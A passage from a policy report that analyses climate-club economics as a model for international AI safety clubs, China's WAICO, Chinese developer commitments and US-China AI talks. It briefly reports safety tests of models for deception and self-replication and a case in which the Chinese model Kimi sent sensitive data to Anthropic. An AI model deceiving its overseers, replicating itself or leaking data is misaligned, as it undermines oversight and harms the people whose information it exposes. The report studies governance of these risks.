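A climate club can therefore achieve less by setting a higher target carbon price. At medium tariffs, a target of $100 produced a lower average carbon price worldwide than a target of $50, because so few regions joined. A country that bears a tenth of the damage has to raise its price from $2.50 to $25 to join a club with a $25 target, and from $10 to $100 to join one with a $100 target, but the tariff on outsiders is no higher.

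Nordhaus's follow-up, *Dynamic climate clubs* (2021), covers many periods instead of one and adds technical progress. It concludes that deep cuts need both trade penalties and rapid improvement in clean technology, because penalties alone can't overcome the cost of the cuts and countries can still free-ride when clean technology is cheap.

The 2015 model also assumes that outsiders don't retaliate. Nordhaus would change trade law to permit the tariff and forbid retaliation, but many of the countries facing the tariff would have to consent to that change. Tarr (2026), in *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem*, instead tries to work within existing World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. Members would commit to net-zero emissions by 2050 and impose high import tariffs and export taxes on carbon-intensive products traded with non-members. They would also restrict these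 products at home, presumably because WTO rules more readily permit conservation measures that also apply to domestic producers.

### Which economies start the club

*Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025) models a climate club in which outsiders can retaliate. The model covers 18 industries and 19 countries and regions, using data from 2014. Each club member charges outsiders whatever tariff benefits it most, typically about 17 per cent, far more than Nordhaus had in mind. Outsiders set their tariffs against members in the same way.

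After the founders form the club, other countries decide in rounds whether to join. If the European Union and the United States are the founders, Brazil, Canada, South Korea and Turkey join in the first round because they trade heavily with the founders. Each new member increases the penalty for countries still outside. China joins in the fifth round, and India and Australia in the sixth. Eventually every country joins, so none pays the tariff.

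Who founds the club determines how strict it can be. The table shows the highest carbon price at which every country still joins, and compares the resulting cut in emissions with the 41 per cent cut that an ideal worldwide carbon tax would achieve.

| Founders | Highest carbon price per tonne | Cut in global emissions | Share of the ideal cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | $36 | 13.4% | 33% |
| EU and United States | $53 | 18.6% | 45% |
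| EU, United States and China | $89 | 28.0% | 68% |

Leaving China out of the founding group reduces the club's possible effect by about a third, even though China joins later. The founders need a large market so they can put pressure on other countries by threatening to restrict access to it, and China has one of the largest.

These results assume that each government considers only its own country's income and the climate damage it believes its own people suffer. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour also assume that leaving the club harms a country's reputation, and that this harm increases as the club grows. Even so, the comparison between founders is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

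It is also discouraging for 2026, because the United States announced in January that it would withdraw from the UN climate convention itself, according to Columbia Law School's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* (2026). That leaves the EU as the only one of the three that might plausibly start such a club soon.

### Why outsiders might fight back

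Falkner doubts that a tariff would make a large country join a club, and thinks the country would be more likely to challenge the tariff. When the EU tried to make foreign airlines pay for their emissions, the United States, China and India all objected. Congress passed a law in 2012 letting the government forbid American airlines from taking part, and China held up orders for Airbus aircraft. The EU suspended the charge for flights to and from other continents. Four years later, the UN's aviation agency agreed on a weaker worldwide scheme. The EU's threat therefore had some effect, but the outsiders largely chose the terms.

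The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is the main precedent for trade penalties that worked. It restricted trade with non-members, and nobody challenged this under trade law. Falkner argues this was because all the major economies had already accepted the protocol. The penalties therefore fell on smaller countries that had yet to join, so their success is weak evidence that a club could use penalties to bring in a great power.

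Bargaining inside the club is another problem. Supporters often cite the GATT, which grew from 23 countries into a nearly universal trade organisation, but GATT members expected to profit from each deal, whereas climate negotiators mostly divide up costs. Falkner thinks few major emitters besides the EU would agree to a treaty that exposed them to sanctions. Falkner and colleagues add that Nordhaus explains how the club would work once it existed, but not how governments would come to agree on it.

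Outsiders may also not accept a small group's right to set rules for them. Falkner discusses a proposal by the political scientist Robyn Eckersley for a council of 8 to 23 countries, including both the largest emitters and the countries most at risk, which would negotiate first and then take the result to all the members of the UN climate convention. Falkner expects the old disputes to reappear inside the council. The large emitters also don't particularly want a privileged seat, because they want to be free to set their own targets.

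### A club without a penalty

The G7 set up the Climate Club in 2022 at Germany's suggestion. It helps countries cooperate on cleaner heavy industry, for instance by working towards common definitions of low-carbon steel, but it imposes no penalty on outsiders. C2ES, an American climate policy organisation, warned around the time of the launch that too many members would lead to weak commitments, while overly demanding rules would put off developing countries that the club needed.

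The club chose broad membership. It has grown from the G7 countries to 46 members, according to *Climate club politics* (Unger, 2026), a review of 136 publications. Turkey joined Germany as co-chair in December 2025, and the Turkish government's *Türkiye and Germany to Co-Chair the Climate Club* (2025) describes the club as "open, inclusive, and ambitious". The club is still active in 2026, but a country that stays out loses little except access to meetings and technical help.

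Unger found no existing climate club that uses tariffs or binding sanctions. Most share knowledge and support policymaking, and some mainly attract countries that already comply. For instance, most members of the Powering Past Coal Alliance either had no coal power when they joined or had almost finished phasing it out. The EU and the United States came closest to a club with a penalty when they negotiated from 2021 to 2024 over a tax on imported high-emission steel, but the talks failed. The United States had wanted the arrangement to exclude China, which makes more steel than any other country.

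Climate negotiations that include all countries are also doing badly. The UN climate conference in Antalya ended in November 2026 without agreement on its planned "pact" (Carbon Brief, *COP31*, 2026). Shales (2026), in *After the COP31 Collapse, the ETC Pins Hopes on Coalitions*, notes that this was the first failure to agree on a main text since 2009, and that some advocates now place their hopes in smaller coalitions. A weak club may therefore be better than what its members could get elsewhere, even if it falls far short of the economists' model.

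### A charge without a club

The EU penalises some imports for their emissions but has not formed a club with other countries. Its carbon border adjustment mechanism charges importers of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, electricity and hydrogen for the emissions from making them. Importers have had to report these emissions since October 2023. They owe the charge on goods imported from January 2026, but will not start paying until 2027. The charge starts small and rises until 2034 as European producers lose their free emission permits. Unger classes the mechanism as a domestic policy because no other country helps to set it.

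Farrokhi and Lashkaripour estimate that charges of this general kind do little to cut emissions directly. If every country added the best possible border taxes to its own carbon tax, global emissions would fall by only another 1.3 per cent, which is 3.4 per cent of the further cut that full cooperation would achieve. The border taxes don't cover anything that isn't traded, and they lower the world price of fuel, so countries without a carbon tax burn more.

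The EU's version could be more effective because importers can deduct any carbon price already paid in the country of origin. If the EU would charge €80 at the border on a tonne of Turkish steel, Turkey can collect the €80 instead. The exporter pays the same either way, so the Turkish government has a good reason to introduce a carbon price, at least for exports.

Several of the EU's trading partners have moved toward carbon pricing. Turkey, which sends about two-fifths of its exports to the EU, passed a law in July 2025 to create an emissions trading scheme. India has been setting up a carbon market. In March 2025 China extended its own market from power stations to steel, cement and aluminium, which are among the products subject to the EU's carbon border charge.

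The timing fits the theory, but it doesn't show how much the charge contributed. China started its carbon market in 2021, before the EU had adopted the charge, and had long planned to add heavy industry. Turkey is the most convincing case because it depends heavily on the European market. Both countries also give companies many free permits, so a company in either carbon market may pay far less than the European price.

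Other governments fought the charge, as Falkner would expect. Russia began a WTO dispute in May 2025, and India and China have repeatedly called the charge unfair. In August 2025 the United States, which has no national carbon price, got the EU to promise to look for more flexibility in applying the charge. So far, the partners that depend most on the EU seem to have adapted, while the strongest have mostly bargained or objected.

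### What an AI club could withhold

In AI, a safety rule such as mandatory pre-deployment testing would take the place of the carbon price. A developer that accepts the rule faces delays and loses sales, while most of the benefit goes to other people. A penalty for staying outside the club could change the developer's decision, just as a tariff could change a country's.

However, a penalty that persuades most countries to join a club does less to reduce risk from AI than from climate change. Cutting a tonne of carbon emissions helps the climate equally wherever it happens, so a climate club with 14 of Nordhaus's 15 regions would be a major success, whereas an AI club of the same size might lack the only region that matters. Nordhaus also warns that the model does not cover damage that becomes catastrophic beyond some threshold.

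Advanced chips are the strongest candidate for a club good, but the United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022, mainly for military reasons. China therefore already faces the penalty for staying outside, and no safety rule it could adopt would end it. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. The deal showed that the restrictions could be part of a bargain, although the United States asked for money rather than safety commitments.

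China has also tried to reduce its reliance on American chips. In 2025 its regulators discouraged companies from buying some of Nvidia's products, partly to help domestic makers such as Huawei. Chinese chips are less powerful and harder to get in large numbers, so American chips are still valuable, but a club can't count on that lasting for decades.

The threat of losing market access is strongest against developers that sell subscriptions or run their models for customers. It is weaker against those that publish their weights, because users such as Airbnb pay them nothing anyway. A club can order an app store to remove DeepSeek's app, but it would have much more trouble stopping a company from running a copy of the model on its own servers.

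**Access to restricted models** is easy to withhold, as the European Commission found when it asked for Mythos. It would reward a country without a frontier developer, because the country's banks and hospitals could use such a model to find flaws in their own software. It is a poor reward for a rival, though, because giving Z.ai a model like Mythos for joining would hand it a hacking tool and a source of answers for training the next GLM. The reward also loses value quickly, as Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 showed.

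Warnings of software flaws already work as a club good on a small scale. Microsoft tells selected security companies about flaws in its products shortly before it publishes the fixes. In 2025, after attackers exploited flaws in its SharePoint software, Microsoft investigated whether the programme had leaked and stopped giving some Chinese members sample attack code. Restricting membership made sense because an early warning can also help an attacker. But people in China and the United States use much of the same software. If a club kept a warning from a Chinese hospital, criminals might break into the hospital's computers and use them to attack somebody in a member country.

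### Certifying countries and sharing chips

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an international organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. Each country would regulate its own developers, and the organisation would check whether the country's rules and enforcement met a common standard. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips.

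Aviation has a similar system. The UN's aviation agency audits how well countries supervise their airlines, and the United States can stop airlines from adding American routes if their home country falls short of the agency's standards. Certifying countries also reduces the risk that inspections reveal too much, because foreign inspectors would mostly examine a regulator's work and might not need to see an unreleased model. However, it would be hard to tell from outside whether a regulator was honest about a favoured national company. The scheme also leaves out military AI.

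The import ban would resemble a uniform tariff more than a carbon duty. If companies use AI to design products, write software and run warehouses, a ban on goods with uncertified AI anywhere in the supply chain could eventually cover most of a country's exports. That would be very costly even for China, but also for the members. Unlike a small tariff, a ban would raise no money for the countries that impose it, and it would take goods away from their own consumers. Outsiders might reasonably doubt that members would go through with it.

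Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes a club that relies more on rewards. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. Members would make three commitments: to regulate their own frontier AI, to share its benefits widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out, and to stop non-members from undercutting the first two. The United States and its allies could start the club because they control most of the supply chain for advanced chips.

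Researchers disagree about whether sharing benefits makes a club more stable. Nordhaus rules out payments between members. If three members divide 300 equally, two can propose to take 110 each and leave 80 for the third, and any new division can be overturned in the same way. *Climate clubs and carbon border adjustments*, Lashkaripour's overview of later research, treats redistribution as "the price of sustaining participation" for countries that would otherwise lose from joining. O'Keefe's plan seems closer to the second view. The plan avoids some of the instability Nordhaus describes if members promise a fixed benefit, such as access to computing power, and don't renegotiate the division every year.

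Both proposals look more useful for winning over third countries than for winning over China. Brazil or Indonesia might accept safety rules in return for chips, since neither has a frontier developer to slow down. Their membership would reduce the number of places where a developer could escape the rules, though it would not directly make DeepSeek safer.

### The EU's code of practice

The nearest thing to such a club today is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but the underlying AI Act binds any developer that puts a model on the European market. A company that breaks the Act's rules on general-purpose models risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable,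 the Commission could start enforcing those rules in August 2026.

| Developer | Response to the code |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Signed |
| xAI | Signed only the safety and security chapter |
| Meta | Refused |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu | Not on the first list of signatories in August 2025 |

Signatories to the code get an easier way to show that they comply with the Act. This benefit is small, and it wasn't enough for Meta, which said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. But the Act applies to Meta anyway, and since the company's 2025 revenue was about $200 billion, the largest possible fine would be around $6 billion. The fine is for breaking the Act rather than for refusing to sign the code, so a developer can avoid it only by complying or by leaving the European market.

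Developers can choose to leave a market. Meta's licences for some of its Llama models that handle images gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU. Europeans lost access to those models, while Meta gave up very little because it was giving them away.

The law is also a weaker threat to the Chinese developers. DeepSeek earns far less than Meta and has far fewer assets in Europe that the Commission could seize. The Act's safety duties apply mainly to the most capable models, a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek's V3, the model behind its rise to fame in early 2025, was probably below that threshold. The Commission can add models below it, but a developer that trains efficiently may reach a dangerous capability before the duties apply automatically.

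### When the penalty stops working

The mechanism could fail for an outsider with its own chips, market and models, as the same invented numbers illustrate. As before, the country gets 2 from its own restraint, and each total combines costs and benefits.

| Situation | Total if it joins | Total if it stays out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining costs 10, and outsiders pay a penalty of 9 | −8 | −9 | It joins |
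| Its own chips and customers reduce the penalty to 5 | −8 | −5 | It stays out |
| The penalty of 9 continues even if it joins | −17 | −9 | It stays out |
| Stricter rules raise the cost of joining to 15 | −13 | −9 | It stays out |
| Cheaper safety methods reduce the cost to 6, with a penalty of 5 | −4 | −5 | It joins |

China's own chip industry and its hundreds of millions of AI users put it somewhere near the second row. The third row may be the bigger obstacle. American officials restrict chips because they don't want China's armed forces to have the best AI, and a Chinese law on pre-deployment testing would not change that. Beijing would have to believe that Washington would lift the restrictions if China complied, and it has little reason to believe this after several years in which the controls changed for reasons unrelated to safety.

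Washington could make a narrower offer by selling a limited number of chips to Chinese data centres that accepted safety checks, and ending sales if they broke the rules. This would limit the military risk, but it would still give China more computing power. Members would have to decide whether safer Chinese models were worth having if they were also more capable.

China has shown that it will retaliate. On 3 December 2024, a day after the United States tightened its chip controls, China banned exports to the United States of three materials used in electronics and weapons: gallium, germanium and antimony. When the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145 per cent in April 2025, China raised its own to 125 per cent and restricted exports of rare earths. The two governments cut the tariffs a month later. A 2 per cent tariff tied to a clear condition would be less provocative, but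 it would also be a very small penalty compared with falling behind in what both governments see as a race.

Retaliation matters even if it doesn't hurt the members very much. If China's response harms the members by 6 units and they value its participation at 4, they would be better off dropping the penalty, and China knows it. Their threat to penalize China is more credible if they value its participation highly or can buy the restricted minerals elsewhere. Penalties against smaller outsiders avoid most of this problem, because those countries depend on the members much more than the members depend on them.

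The last row of the table suggests that a club could make joining easier. Nordhaus later found that penalties and better technology work best together, and the same is probably true of AI. If a club publishes a fast, reliable way to test a model for dangerous capabilities, joining becomes easier for every developer, including those the club can't threaten with penalties. The club could also begin with a rule that is easy to follow, such as reporting serious incidents, for which a modest penalty might be enough.

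## Rival institutions and the spread of norms to non-members

China responded to American chip controls and tariffs with export bans and tariffs of its own. A country left out of a safety club can also respond more mildly, by founding a competing body or by adopting the club's rules without joining, and China has done some of both. Critics of clubs tend to predict competing bodies, while defenders tend to predict adoption of the rules.

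### How dissatisfied states create competing bodies

The political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane gave the standard account of the first response in *Contested Multilateralism* (2014). In what they call competitive regime creation, a coalition unhappy with an existing institution founds a new one to challenge it. The older institution must have established rules, and the new one's rules must conflict with them or change them significantly. States can also take their case to another existing body, a strategy Morse and Keohane call regime shifting.

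A country can found a rival institution while belonging to the existing one. Germany was a member of the International Energy Agency when it led the creation of a separate agency for renewable energy in 2009. China was a member of the World Bank, with about 5 per cent of the votes, when it proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2013, where it now has just over a quarter of the votes. A country may found a rival body because it has too little influence in the old one, so a new Chinese AI organisation is not in itself evidence that exclusion was the cause.

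### From a declaration to an organisation

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The text, which China (2025) later submitted to a UN commission, gives development and security equal weight and calls for open and fair governance. It supports testing AI systems according to their level of risk and opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development. The Initiative was only a declaration, with no members or staff.

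In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with its headquarters in Shanghai. Li warned of an AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. A year later, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding treaty, as Stan (2026) reports in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*. The Council of Europe's convention on AI took about twice as long to negotiate than WAICO's treaty, but it imposes legal duties that WAICO apparently does not.

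The founders included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* (2026). No Western country signed. Eight more countries signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November there were 38 founding members.

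The standing committee of China's legislature approved the treaty on 6 November, which made China the first member to ratify it. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman told reporters that China would keep working to get the organisation running.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes WAICO as "an independent intergovernmental international organization" (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Its treaty sets out its functions, structure, decision procedures and conditions of membership. Xinhua reported in July that WAICO would focus on training and joint research for developing countries, matching countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's role in AI governance.

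According to the same report, joining would not put "unnecessary" constraints on any country's AI development or stop it from working with others. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a group of communications authorities in former Soviet states, lists the promotion of safe and ethical AI among the organization's aims. But none of these accounts mentions any power to test a model, inspect a developer or penalise a member.

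### The study of fifteen arrangements

Writing in June 2026, a month before the signing, Guey and colleagues used public documents to classify fifteen prominent arrangements by how they admit members, how much formal structure they have and what they emphasise. They chose the arrangements to represent Western bodies, UN bodies, regional strategies of developing countries and Chinese-led projects.

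They gave each arrangement 0, 0.5 or 1 for its emphasis on each of several principles, and combined five of the scores into an index of orientation:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The last column of the table shows how many of five features each arrangement has: a public charter, permanent staff, its own budget, voting rules and a clear list of members.

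| Arrangement | Entry | Orientation | Breadth (0–1) | Formal machinery (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Open to all | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Global AI Governance Initiative | Open to all | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI | Club | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | Open to all | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Bletchley summit | Club | −1.0 | 0.60 | 2 |
| The Network | Shared values | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
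| Hiroshima process | Shared values | −1.5 | 0.30 | 3 |
| EU AI Act | Regional | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

Only WAICO and the 2023 Initiative opened membership to every state, set no test of shared values, and emphasized sovereignty and development. Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would fill a real gap. None of the eight Western-led arrangements made closing the AI divide between rich and poor countries a central goal, while six of the other seven did.

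The index is less useful for judging safety because it groups safety with human rights. A body that gave high priority to the dangers of AI but none to human rights would look partly Western. A text that gave full weight to all five principles would score +1, the same as UNESCO's recommendation. WAICO's high score therefore shows only that its founding statements put more weight on other things, not that it neglects safety.

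Guey and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. They compared a statement of intent with finished legal texts, chose the two main axes themselves, and did not test whether independent coders would agree on the scores. Also, four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, which may make them more willing to take Chinese statements of openness at face value. They published their data, so others can change the scores.

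Their three predictions have held up fairly well. They expected WAICO to attract mainly developing countries, and it has. They expected it to set no political condition for entry, and published accounts of the treaty mention none. They also expected it to share few members with the Global Partnership on AI, a group founded mostly by rich democracies. That is mostly right, although Brazil and Serbia belong to both.

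Other founders also work with Western governments and do not seem to think they have to choose a side. South Africa signed the September 2026 call for mandatory testing of frontier models, and Georgia has signed the Council of Europe's convention. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, three weeks before it signed the WAICO treaty.

### Whether exclusion caused WAICO

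The timing gives some support to the idea that exclusion pushed China to found its own body. Li proposed WAICO eight months after the Network's first meeting, and Chinese officials have complained about exclusive groups since 2023. Guey and colleagues call WAICO competitive regime creation in Morse and Keohane's sense, at least insofar as it competes with the Western clubs.

But China issued the 2023 Initiative before the Network existed, and before the Bletchley summit, to which Britain had invited China. The G7, a club without China, had already begun the Hiroshima process that May. Even so, China's complaint in the Initiative was about groups that obstruct other countries' AI development and disrupt supply chains, which fits American chip controls much better than a club for testing models. Admitting China to the Network in 2024 would not have removed those controls.

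Membership of the Network, a technical group of ten, also could not have given China what it wanted from WAICO, which was to lead developing countries and spread its technology among them. Xi presented WAICO as an answer to "the call of the Global South", according to Daily News' *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China founded it despite already belonging to the UN, whose scientific panel and dialogue on AI are open to every country. The United States had also given China an opportunity. Three days before Li's speech, the Trump administration published a plan to export American AI to allies and counter Chinese influence in international bodies.

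So China would probably have founded something like WAICO even as a member of the Network. Exclusion may have made the project easier to promote to other countries, since China could contrast its open membership with Western clubs. The theory that exclusion was decisive would be stronger if China had asked to join the Network and been refused, but no such request is publicly known.

Whether WAICO competes much with the Network is also doubtful. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a private discussion among AI policy specialists that July. Speakers called WAICO "more of an optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They also said that few African countries had taken part, which is hard to reconcile with Reuters' count of ten. Guey and colleagues think WAICO most resembles "a caucus with an address", where developing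 countries could agree on positions to take to larger forums.

Under Morse and Keohane's definition, the new body's rules must conflict with the old ones or significantly change them. WAICO has no rules on testing, so a country can join it and still accept everything the Network publishes. The harm to safety is therefore small so far. It would be greater if members later voted together at the UN against mandatory testing, or if China persuaded them that the West was using such testing to hold them back. Several participants in the July discussion worried that WAICO and Pax Silica together would encourage people to see AI governance as a contest between two camps.

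A Chinese testing initiative may become a more direct rival to the Network. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, launched it at a UN summit in Geneva on 8 July 2026. It asked organisations around the world to pool their tools and benchmarks, which is close to what the Network does. China's absence from the Network would matter less if the two groups shared methods, but if they developed incompatible tests, a good result from one might mean little to the other.

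### China's counterpart to the safety institutes

Some evidence also supports the opposite prediction, that outsiders copy what clubs do. The Network held its first meeting, without China, in November 2024. In February 2025, at a side event of the Paris summit, Chinese research institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as the country's counterpart to the safety institutes.

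The association brings together existing organisations, including Tsinghua, Peking University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. In a June 2025 study of its origins for the Carnegie Endowment, Scott Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest found that its main job, at least at first, was to represent China in international discussions of AI, whereas Britain's AISI was founded largely to test models. The association cannot make DeepSeek or Alibaba hand over a model before release. AISI cannot compel a developer either, but it has a large technical staff and agreements with several companies.

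The association's English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name puts development first and calls it a research network. This suggests that the founders had foreign institutes partly in mind, and it makes the association the clearest case of a Chinese body imitating a club. China already had regulators and testing laboratories, but it lacked an organisation that foreign safety institutes would recognise as their equivalent.

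### What Chinese developers have promised

In December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed AI safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance with close links to the government. Of these three, only Zhipu had signed the international commitments in Seoul, so the Chinese commitments covered two leading developers that the international ones did not.

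The Chinese companies promised to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models, and support research on frontier risks. Singer compared their commitments with the Seoul text in January 2025 and saw Chinese and Western companies converging. The largest difference is that the Chinese commitments, unlike the Seoul text, don't oblige a company to hold back a model whose risks it considers intolerable.

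In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework with "red lines" for intolerable risks and "yellow lines" as early warnings, much like the thresholds in American companies' frameworks. The laboratory then tested recent models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, deception and self-replication. None crossed a red line, but the testers could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for help with biological and chemical weapons. The laboratory published more about these dangers than most Chinese companies had, though its framework does not bind those companies.

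DeepSeek's December 2026 risk policy comes closer to a promise to hold back a dangerous model, since it says the company may withhold a model's weights. DeepSeek adopted it nearly two years after the Seoul signatories were due to publish their frameworks.

How well Chinese companies keep their promises is harder to compare, because they publish less. Zhipu, for example, missed the Seoul deadline for a framework and published no results on GLM-5.2's safeguards. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, graded eight developers on their safety practices. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google a C. xAI, Meta, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba all received grades in the D range.

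Meta, xAI and Zhipu had signed in Seoul, but they did not do clearly better than DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had not, so joining a club doesn't explain the results. Nationality doesn't either, since two American companies scored about as badly as the Chinese ones. The institute had cautioned in an earlier edition that its method might be unfair to Chinese developers, who rely less on voluntary self-governance because the law already regulates them. A company may run tests for its regulator and publish nothing. The grades are therefore better evidence of how open companies are than of how safe their models are.

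### Imitation or reasons of their own

Chinese safety measures may resemble Western ones without having come from them. In July 2023, before the Hiroshima code or the Bletchley summit, China issued rules that require many public chatbots to pass a security assessment before launch. A technical standard of February 2024 lists 31 risks that developers should test for, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". The Chinese government did not get the idea of checking models for political content from a safety club, and companies that already had to test for it could add other tests fairly cheaply.

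Domestic motives do less to explain measures against biological weapons or loss of control, which became more prominent in the second version of China's national AI safety framework in September 2025. Chinese officials could have adopted these concerns from abroad or reached them independently by looking at the same models. In the July 2026 discussion, some participants thought Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously only once they saw evidence of artificial general intelligence, while others thought recent American actions and model releases had already begun to change policymakers' views.

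The best evidence of borrowing is in the risk categories that officials use. Tanner and colleagues report that participants found the international AI safety report's three categories (misuse, malfunction and systemic risks) in Chinese AI law, where they now guide the tracking of risks. But that report came out of the Bletchley summit, which China attended, and China nominated an expert to the report's advisory panel. Zhipu also signed the Seoul commitments. In these cases, the ideas spread through arrangements that included Chinese participants, so the cases are weak evidence that an outsider will adopt a club's rules.

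A company that holds back its best weights to earn money from them can also look, from outside, much like one that holds them back because they are dangerous. Participants said that Chinese developers were becoming less open and releasing models in stages under commercial pressure. The motive would be clearer if withholding a model cost a company money, but DeepSeek's policy is too recent for anyone to know what it would do in that case.

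Overall, Chinese developers and officials have adopted the clubs' vocabulary and some of their methods, such as thresholds and tests for dangerous capabilities. There is much less sign that they have accepted the most demanding part, stopping when a model fails a test, and the same is true of several companies inside the clubs.

### States without a frontier developer

Most states are neither frontier powers nor members of the clubs that make rules for them. A UN advisory body reported in 2024 that 118 countries took part in none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN, while seven countries took part in all of them. *Economic Daily*, a Chinese state newspaper, complained in November 2026 that developing countries are seriously under-represented. The UN's count supports this claim, though China has an interest in making it.

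These states have reason to object, because people everywhere use the same models and may suffer the same accidents. They also depend on others for access. Tanner and colleagues report that many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance that they could keep using American frontier models after the US government delayed the release of Claude Fable 5.

The usual reply is that giving these states a seat would do little to restrain the companies that build the models. The UN's scientific panel found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. Adding all 118 countries to a club would hardly increase the share of frontier development it covers.

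Those governments might also want the club to help build up countries' AI capacity. In the more than 1,500 written submissions the UN received before its first Global Dialogue on AI in July 2026, governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. A testing club that had to serve both aims might have less time for testing.

The reply is right about restraint but doesn't address the complaint about consent. A government can reasonably want a say in rules that affect its people even if it has no developer to restrain. It may also know things the members don't. Tests in languages such as Kiswahili helped the Network find that safeguards vary by language, and Kenya is its only African member.

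WAICO gives such governments a seat, but not necessarily much influence over the models. China has offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, according to The Decoder's *China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is President Xi's clearest play*. If the 37 other founding members took all the places, they would get an average of about 27 each per year. The training could help a country develop its own testers, but it would not entitle them to examine DeepSeek's next model before release. Kenya's place in the Network likewise does not entitle it to examine OpenAI's next model before release.

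## Agreements that bring rival developers in

A deal between the United States and China would cover most frontier development even if no other country joined. The two governments have discussed AI on and off since 2024 but have agreed on very little that would change what developers do.

### Why the Geneva talks led nowhere

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit. They issued no joint statement and never held a second round.

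Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, blames a mismatch between the delegations. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* puts more weight on who led the delegations. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American one, and a regional department of the foreign ministry led the Chinese one. None of these bodies could test a frontier model or decide whether a company could release it. The two explanations are compatible if experts attended but diplomats ran the talks.

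The channel lapsed after the change of American president in January 2025. The main result while it was open came from the leaders themselves, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society, that was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries in mid-2026.

### Why both governments came back

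Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced its Mythos model. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the policy researcher Lizzi Lee argues that Mythos changed Beijing's thinking. Chinese officials first suspected hype, or a pretext for denying China access. They then began to worry that American companies would build powerful hacking tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese networks exposed. If Lee is right, being shut out of a club good made China more interested in talks, although Anthropic had not restricted the model for that purpose.

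Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, gives a different reason. He told Axios that Beijing hadn't realised how powerful its own open-weight models were, and cited a case in which the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. Brown (2026) reports in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* that the two sides have discussed uncontrolled agents and non-state groups using AI for cyber or biological attacks. Neither government can deal with these dangers by restraining only its own companies.

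Chip export controls have been less of an obstacle to talks than in 2024. When Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, the two sides left chip controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Researchers at Fudan University had expected the new talks to lean towards export controls because trade negotiators were now running them. The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen in November also went ahead, even though the US Commerce Department had tightened the controls again three days earlier.

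Singer opposes any "chips for safety" deal, in which the United States would ease its chip controls in return for Chinese safety measures. Keeping the two issues separate protects the safety talks from the chip dispute, but it leaves the United States with little to offer if China refuses a request.

### What each government announced

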